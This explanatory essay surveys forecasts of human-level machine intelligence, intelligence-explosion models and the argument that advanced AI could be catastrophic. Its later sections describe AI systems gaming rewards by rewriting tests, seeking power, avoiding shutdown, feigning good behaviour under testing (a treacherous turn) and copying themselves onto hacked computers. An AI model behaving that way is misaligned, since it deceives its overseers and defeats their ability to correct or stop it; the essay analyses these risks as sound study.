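# How much concern human-level machine intelligence warrants: the arguments and the forecasts

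## Human-level machine intelligence and the people who forecast it

Human-level machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the full range of human work. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and the companies that build AI have all published estimates of when it will arrive and what will follow, and these differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, sees a 10% to 20% risk that AI will kill off humanity within the next few decades, as Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gives a "0% chance" that AI ends the world by 2030, according to Revell's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (2026).

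One person could accept both estimates, because Huang's only runs to 2030 and Hinton's covers decades. The two men do disagree, since Huang dismisses Hinton's figure as "not grounded on science", but we can't tell how much from their published numbers. Disagreement is easier to measure when people answer the same question with the same deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group already worried about AI gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a disaster of similar permanence) by 2100, while a sceptical group gave 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, and loose wording is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

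Loose wording does explain a good deal of the wider debate, though.

### Four thresholds

The largest surveys use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their threshold. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about it in late 2023. By their definition, HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also told them to think about feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that works in one laboratory but that nobody has bought would count.

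The same survey had a separate question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In principle this is nearly the same event as HLMI, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The researchers' combined forecast nonetheless reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of full automation of labour in 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, and quoting only one of them leaves out half of what the researchers said.

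Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Another approach scores a system on ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. A related term, transformative AI, is defined by effect rather than ability, and means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

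One of the most exact definitions of AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

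Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

| Threshold | What the machines must do | Physical work | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Counts | Below human labour |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better than human workers | Counts | Below human labour |
| AGI (the expert panel's definition) | 90% of useful tasks in every desk occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Does not count | Up to five times human labour |
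| Superintelligence | Nearly every cognitive field, far better than the best humans | Does not count | No limit |

Suppose a company sells a system that does the desk work of every office occupation better than nine in ten professionals, but costs three times a human salary to run and cannot wire a house. That system is AGI by the panel's definition, but it is not HLMI, because it costs too much and cannot do the wiring. If the company kept the system for internal use, it would not be AGI by the panel's definition either, because nobody could buy it.

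These details affect the forecast dates. The panel's median forecast for its version of AGI was 2050. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's median in early 2026 was about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. The seventeen-year gap comes partly from disagreement about technology and partly from the lower bar, but we can't tell from the two dates alone how much each contributes.

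Superintelligence need not arrive at the same time as human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after HLMI, and the median answers were 10% and 60%. Much of the argument about danger depends on the time between HLMI and superintelligence, because a long gap leaves time to notice and correct mistakes.

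As of December 2026, AI systems can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, write software, find and exploit security flaws, and speed up AI research. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, cyber capability and research over one year. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. These abilities fall short of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, including manual work, for less than people charge.

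### When, how much, and for better or worse

In public argument, people tend to conflate three questions: when machines will cross a threshold, how large the effect will be, and whether it will be good or bad. An answer to one implies very little about the others. One person may expect AGI by 2030 but little change in offices by 2040, while another may expect it in 2070 and think it will remake the economy within a few years of its arrival, to nearly everyone's benefit.

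Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of a capability into three stages. It first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then products and workplaces use it widely, and then it measurably shifts productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its economic effects. So a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The length of the gaps between stages is open to dispute. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

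In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes from HLMI. The terms "optimist" and "pessimist" describe which kind of outcome a person considers more likely, and many optimists still think the chance of disaster is well above zero.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

The bad outcomes need the same care. Extinction is the death of all humans (one large tournament also counted a fall of the population below 5,000). A global catastrophe, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and in its earlier work, is an event that kills more than one in ten of all living people within five years. With today's population that means over 800 million deaths, several times the toll of the Second World War, and it would still leave billions of people to rebuild. Forecasters rate it as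 a good deal likelier than extinction. In a 2022 tournament the median AI expert gave 12% to a catastrophe caused by AI by the end of the century and 3% to extinction, against 2.1% and 0.38% for the median superforecaster, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It could in principle happen without anybody dying, so it does not fit on that scale of deaths. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so we cannot tell from the answers how much of the respondents' worry was about death and how much was about losing control.

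In conversation, people call their probability that AI leads to disaster p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Lists of p(doom) figures therefore mix estimates of different outcomes. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction, while the 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's higher number therefore does not mean that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton is.

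### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers know the technology at first hand and have watched it improve. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in six leading venues in the previous year, but cautioned that these are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". People with deep technical knowledge also disagree with each other. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the same technology. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about its risks. LeCun, however, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

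Superforecasters are generalists who have proved accurate in past forecasting tournaments. The case for trusting their forecasts is that they have given probabilities on hundreds of questions and then seen the answers. But those questions mostly resolved within months or a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, describes them as accurate "over short time horizons". Nobody has been able to check whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

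AI safety specialists work on preventing AI from causing large-scale harm. They have usually spent more time than anyone else on the arguments for catastrophe and the replies to them. They are also a self-selected group, since people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to enter the field. Among the researchers in the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. This could be because thinking about the risk helps people recognize it, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

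Staff of AI companies see systems before the public does, but they also have money and reputation at stake, and it is not obvious which way this pushes them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Axios noted that many people took the statement for either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. LeCun, who now runs a rival company, calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Huang, at the opposite end of the argument, sells the chips the industry runs on. These commercial interests are a reason to examine all their forecasts more closely, but they don't show that any of the forecasts are wrong.

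AI company leaders predict faster progress than other informed people do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

Economists know how earlier technologies spread and what held them back, such as the cost of reorganising a business, regulation, or a shortage of some other input. They are less qualified to predict what the next AI system will be able to do, and a forecast based on past technologies may be wrong if AI is a different kind of technology.

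Published "expert" figures often blend several of these groups. The 277 experts who answered the panel's questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. People who build AI are a minority of such a panel, so its median does not measure their opinion.

### How to read a median, a mean and a conditional forecast

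Suppose five people estimate the probability of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 16%. If the most worried person moves from 62% to 95%, the mean rises to almost 23% and the median stays at 5%.

When Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Both figures are valid summaries. The median is the middle answer and doesn't reflect how extreme the others are, so a median of 5% doesn't show that the field agrees on 5%. The mean is the better guide if you think each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives every answer equal weight, including the very high ones.

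Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability of HLMI by that year. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves to get a combined forecast. It gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, with a good deal of probability on years much earlier and much later than 2047.

A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else happens first. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, given different rates of AI progress. The experts' median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work.

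To get from there to a plain probability, a person has to say how likely each scenario is. Take someone who accepts both of those figures, treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 30% chance:

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%

Someone who accepts the same two figures but gives rapid progress an 80% chance arrives at 8.4%. That is nearly twice the other person's estimate, though they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, not about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. The survey question on the long-run effects of HLMI also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. A researcher who doubts that it ever will could answer 10% for an extremely bad outcome and still think the danger is remote.

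## Why reaching human level would matter so much

Optimists and pessimists about AI both tend to think that human-level machine intelligence would be among the largest events in history, but they disagree about whether it would be a good one. The British statistician Irving John Good described both outcomes in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once people build a machine that can design a better machine, an "explosion" will occur, and that whether it leads to Utopia or the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle it.

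The same pairing of benefit and danger appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think AI that automates AI research could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, but could also cause humanity to lose control of its future.

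The reasoning behind both halves of that claim has several steps, and the early ones are a good deal safer than the last.

### Room above human ability

Human level is only the level people happen to have reached, and machines could pass it. A human brain runs on about twenty watts, and the birth canal limits its size at birth. A data centre can use far more power and space. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the strength of the world champion. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived at the highest intelligence that physics allows.

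This is a strong argument that the ceiling on intelligence is above human level, but it doesn't establish how far above. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord lists several places where progress might stop. Silicon chips have a best possible design, and so do neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. Training data on some subjects may run out. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

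### Copies, speed and numbers

Raising and educating one researcher takes more than twenty years. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold, around the clock, and give them all the same new skill in one update. So a company that trained the first model able to do a researcher's job would be able to put many copies to work right away.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many expert-level AI researchers a company could run. AI models produce text in small chunks called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models working on AI research problems used about 500,000 tokens on what would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, so the range is 2 million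 to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies currently employ. It also assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

The number of AI workers is already rising. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Each agent is not yet equal to a human researcher, and people still set the direction of most of the work.

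A machine doesn't have to reach HLMI to have this effect. The system described in the last section, which does desk work well but can't wire a house, could still do AI research, since that takes place almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because its success is easy to measure and the companies already understand it well. If so, the acceleration could begin before HLMI and help bring it about.

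### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The classic version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

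Good also thought somebody would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The forecast was wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident dates, but the error has little bearing on what would happen once such a machine existed.

A more serious weakness is that Good moved quickly from "could design even better machines" to an explosion. A machine could design a slightly better machine, which designs a very slightly better one, and the whole process could stop not far from where it began. Chalmers made this gap visible by splitting the argument into premises:

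1. There will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence, as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Each premise of his argument also has an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a war that halts research or a decision by people or machines not to go on.

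Chalmers's case for human-level AI is that the brain appears to be a machine that people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. Whether human-level AI would lead to AI beyond any human depends on the method used to build it. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. With machine learning, a developer who has a working system can usually improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Because current AI comes from machine learning, the step beyond human level looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

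The argument depends most on the step to superintelligence, which relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, then 49 generations later the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

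Chalmers finds the thesis plausible and gives the example of Alan Turing, who was only a little more able than an average person on any absolute scale but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. The example shows that a little more ability can produce a far better invention, but not that this would happen again at every generation, as the argument requires.

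Some critics deny that "intelligence" is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replies that his argument works with any ability if having more of it makes a system better at building systems with that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate, but he considers it an open question which other abilities would improve along with it. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people or machines might choose not to continue.

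### A growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a way to put the proportionality question into numbers. Let A be the quality of AI software, and E the research effort that goes into improving it. In suitable units, the equation that Chan and colleagues use comes to this:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

More effort raises the growth rate, and λ (lambda) sets by how much. The growth rate falls as software improves, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. β (beta) sets how quickly the remaining ones get harder.

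In Ho and Whitfill's study of three fields of AI research, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With these values, doubling effort raises the growth rate 2.6-fold. As the software improves, new ideas get harder to find and the growth rate drifts back down. By the time it reaches its old level, the software is about 2.6 times as good as it was, so one doubling of effort has more than doubled how good the software is.

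As long as the researchers are human, the gain ends there, because better software doesn't create more people. Once AI does all the research, better software adds researchers, since halving the computing power each one needs lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. The 2.6-fold improvement then supplies 2.6 times the research effort, which makes the software 3.8 times better, which supplies enough effort for a 6.3-fold improvement, and so on.

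With λ at 0.62 instead, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.5 times better. The improved software then supplies 1.5 times the effort, which produces a 1.3-fold improvement, and the next round produces a 1.2-fold one, so progress continues but slows.

The ratio r = λ/β separates the two cases. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, fades if it is below 1, and continues at a constant rate if it equals 1. The table shows how long each doubling of software quality takes, starting from 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training.

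| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 months | 4.5 months | 10.1 months |
| Nine doublings (512-fold) | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.5 years |

The r = 1.39 column follows the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and the other two repeat it with a lower λ. After the 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the current pace takes about five weeks. If the calculation is taken literally, the doublings in that column get so short that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects that to happen, because some problems have to be solved in order, chips can only run so fast, and r must fall below 1 at some point as software nears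 its physical limits.

The change could be very disruptive even if r is below 1, which people often treat as the line between a momentous change and an ordinary one. The table starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in effort when machines take over from people. Suppose the workforce grows a thousandfold, from thousands of researchers to millions, and r is only 0.61. By the same equation, the world would get about six years of progress in 16 months before the pace fell back to its old level. This is an upper estimate, because it ignores every bottleneck except new ideas getting harder to find.

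Another limitation, Ord points out, is that in most versions of the model A measures how efficiently software runs, so the number of researchers explodes but their intelligence doesn't. This may understate the effect, since companies could also use those researchers to build more intelligent systems. But if some discoveries need a brilliant researcher, even millions of average ones may never make them.

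### Ideas get harder to find

The oldest objection is that research gets harder as it goes on. In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. The growth equation already includes this effect as β, so the dispute is about whether r is above 1 in AI research.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which favours an explosion. But the ranges around them are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 in one field, 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. The first two include values at which progress fades.

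The method may also bias the estimates. The data come from years when AI companies were adding computing power very quickly, and some of the progress credited to good ideas probably came from that added power, which would make the true r lower than estimated. The estimates also leave out most improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make the true r higher. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could distort the result in either direction.

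The λ of 1.40 also looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord describes the standard assumption as a λ of at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, then r is 0.99 and there is no explosion. Refitting the data with a lower λ would also change β, so 0.99 is not a better estimate, but it shows how small a change in the assumptions could bring r below 1. The evidence slightly favours an explosion after full automation.

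### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test new ideas on the same scarce chips that train and serve models. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting to run their tests.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past, so the same chips can run more and more of them. Chan and colleagues note a problem. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for training. The company can now run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it can also train a largest model that would previously have needed twice as much compute. If experiments have to grow with the largest model to be informative, the company can run no more informative experiments than before. In that case, the limited data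 suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

So the outcome depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. Sometimes they can, since developers already forecast the performance of big training runs from much smaller ones. But some ideas only show large benefits at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Better methods of extrapolation might solve this problem, and millions of researchers could look for them. For now the evidence is mixed, and the companies hold most of the data that could settle the question.

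### Steps that stay slow

If machines finished 90% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project would go ten times faster. Improving the machines' work on that 90% wouldn't speed it up any further, but automating 99% of the project would raise the limit to a hundred times. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it already applies in AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

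Pistillo and colleagues expect this to speed up automation, because each task a company automates brings a larger gain than the one before. That explains why companies would want to automate the last tasks, but there is only theory on whether machines will be able to do them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads from task to task fast enough. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

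Other steps are slow because they need a lot of machine time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord thinks that most models of the feedback loop neglect this delay, and he makes the time for one cycle, the "generation time", central to his own model. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster computers let them make the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months, then three. However many doublings follow, all of them together, including the first, take less than four years. The total stays below that limit only because each round is shorter than the last, with no minimum.

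If each round of improvement has a minimum length, progress eventually stops accelerating. Suppose each round makes AI 50% better and takes at least three months. Once rounds are that short, AI gets about five times better every year, which is extremely fast, but the yearly multiple stays the same. Ord finds it plausible that progress will speed up as machines take over the work of improving AI, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off near some limit. Companies could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far that can go.

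It would be hard to tell from the early stages which path the world was on. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would fit both an explosion and the beginning of Ord's tamer path. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a disagreement among experts about whether progress will speed up or level off. New data may not resolve it, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from AI had not reached the level needed for an explosion by September 2026, but were probably getting close.

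### The physical world

An explosion in software would not automatically speed up everything else. Faster chips need new factories, which take years to build. AI can learn to code from millions of attempts that a computer checks in seconds, but in biology the feedback comes from slow, costly experiments. Even Anthropic, which expects a great deal from automated research, has written that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" (quoted in Vincent Conitzer, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). Businesses and governments may also be slow to adopt what the laboratories produce.

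One reply is that AI could also speed up physical research, and wouldn't need to take over much of it to do so. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation in which machines do all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth still became explosive within six years, because better software helped the other sectors and their output funded more research. The model is simple and fitted to recent trends in AI, so the six-year figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

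Physical limits also don't slow everything equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

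## The case that the outcome could be catastrophic

The case for catastrophe requires that very capable AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that people then fail to stop them. It does not require an intelligence explosion, though one would leave less time to correct mistakes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out one of the most careful versions of the case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind at about 5% by 2070, and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

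People who share the concern often begin by comparing humanity to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while people choose how to build and train AI. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much control training gives people over AI.

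### How training can produce goals nobody intended

Programmers train a modern AI system by choosing a way to score its behaviour, rather than by writing goals into its code. An automatic process then adjusts the system until it scores well. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, much of this process is reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warns that training agents to maximise reward could lead them to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026.

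The reward can be a poor measure of what developers want. If a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, an agent that secretly rewrites the tests gets the same reward as one that writes a good program. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming, in which the system satisfies the instructions as written but violates the intention behind them. Developers can fix each trick they notice, but a more capable agent can find tricks that are harder to notice.

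Even with a perfect measure of behaviour, training could produce a system with the wrong goal, because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. An agent that aims to help its users and an agent that aims to get high ratings will act alike as long as helping is the only way to get high ratings. They will act differently once the second agent can manipulate the ratings, and by then thousands of companies may be using it. Carlsmith describes training as a search for systems that perform well on some measure of behaviour, in which the people searching don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives.

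More intelligence would not correct a bad goal. If engineers build a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent makes it better at losing. It may learn that people usually prefer to win, but that knowledge gives it no reason to start winning. Similarly, an AI system could understand human values very well and still pursue something else.

None of this shows how often training goes wrong in practice. Carlsmith finds it plausible that developers could make a lot of progress by training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe. Christiano thinks recent incidents with AI agents have made the danger more than theoretical.

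### Why different goals favour gaining power

A system with an unintended goal might do no harm, but it could become dangerous through the steps it takes towards that goal. For example, a system that tries to maximise a company's profits and one that tries to prove as many theorems as possible would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off. Each therefore has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody trained it to value power or survival. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

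Carlsmith limits the argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system needn't be HLMI, since it could be very bad at most other jobs, such as plumbing.

The argument also applies more strongly to some goals than others. A system whose only aim is to finish the current conversation would gain little from taking over a data centre, because it would finish before the extra computers became useful. A system that manages a project over several years has more to gain, and companies have good commercial reasons to build such systems.

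Unlike earlier dangerous technologies, a power-seeking AI system would resist attempts to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. A capable system might steal money, run copies of itself on rented or hacked computers, and pay or deceive people into doing physical work. It could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling services that people want.

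An AI system that tried to take power would have difficulty succeeding. New chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, and many kinds of research need laboratories and staff. A system that outperforms any single person could still lose to a government with its own AI. Carlsmith treats getting and keeping power as a separate premise from seeking it, and thinks an attempt is more likely than not to fail.

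### Why failures could stay hidden

Engineers normally find faults in a product by testing it, but this works less well if the product can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a system has an unintended long-term goal and can predict that its developers will retrain it if they find out. Its best strategy is to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Grey and Segerie call this a treacherous turn.

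Good test results would then be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes the safety tests. If a misaligned system would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 2%. If a misaligned system recognises the tests and would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to 18%.

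Some of the conditions for an AI system to deceive its testers already exist. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models know when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But a system can recognise a test without using that knowledge to deceive anyone. Carlsmith points out that this kind of deception requires a system to care about what happens after its release, have enough to gain from release, and escape detection by people looking for it. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance.

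Releasing a system doesn't end the uncertainty about whether it is misaligned. A misaligned system might keep behaving well for years because open defiance isn't yet worth the risk, and act only when its chances improve, for instance after failures by other AI systems have thrown society into disorder.

Smaller failures could serve as warnings, but people need time to respond to them. Carlsmith expects a good number of them before any very large one, and thinks they could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back nuclear power, and countries have largely avoided human cloning. But Christiano estimates that the six months after AI research is fully automated could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer appeared. At that speed, an uncorrectable failure could come within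 months of the first alarming one.

### Why developers might release a risky system

Making a system safe may take extra money or time, or reduce its ability, a burden researchers call an alignment tax. A company that avoids it can get ahead of one that doesn't, and the problem gets worse as the number of competitors grows. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back a system that may be unsafe, the chance that all ten hold back is only 35%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. A law that binds all of them would make it more likely that they all hold back, while one early release could push the others to follow.

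Coxon's complaint was mainly about this pressure. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). According to Coxon, they are racing because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it fails to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

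Poor security makes it harder to slow down, because a rival can steal a careful company's methods and use them to get ahead while that company pauses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks fixing security would take at least months, and perhaps as long as a year.

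Some worried researchers think companies use the race as an excuse. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said companies are "overplaying" how far this is purely a coordination problem, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He advises anyone doing something very dangerous to "just slow down". Christiano agrees that each developer could reduce the risk considerably without waiting for the others, though he thinks reducing it to an acceptable level requires national and international coordination. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development.

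### Disasters that need no misalignment

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes bottlenecks that used to protect the public, so that one determined person could do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money. The main examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Few people today have both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. If a tool gave 100 million people the skill, and one in ten million of them had the desire, there would be ten potential attackers.

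A small group could also use obedient AI to take power and keep it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and have sometimes fallen because those people refused to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems could do all these jobs would be much less vulnerable to such refusals. Better alignment doesn't remove this danger, and could increase it if the systems obey the wrong people.

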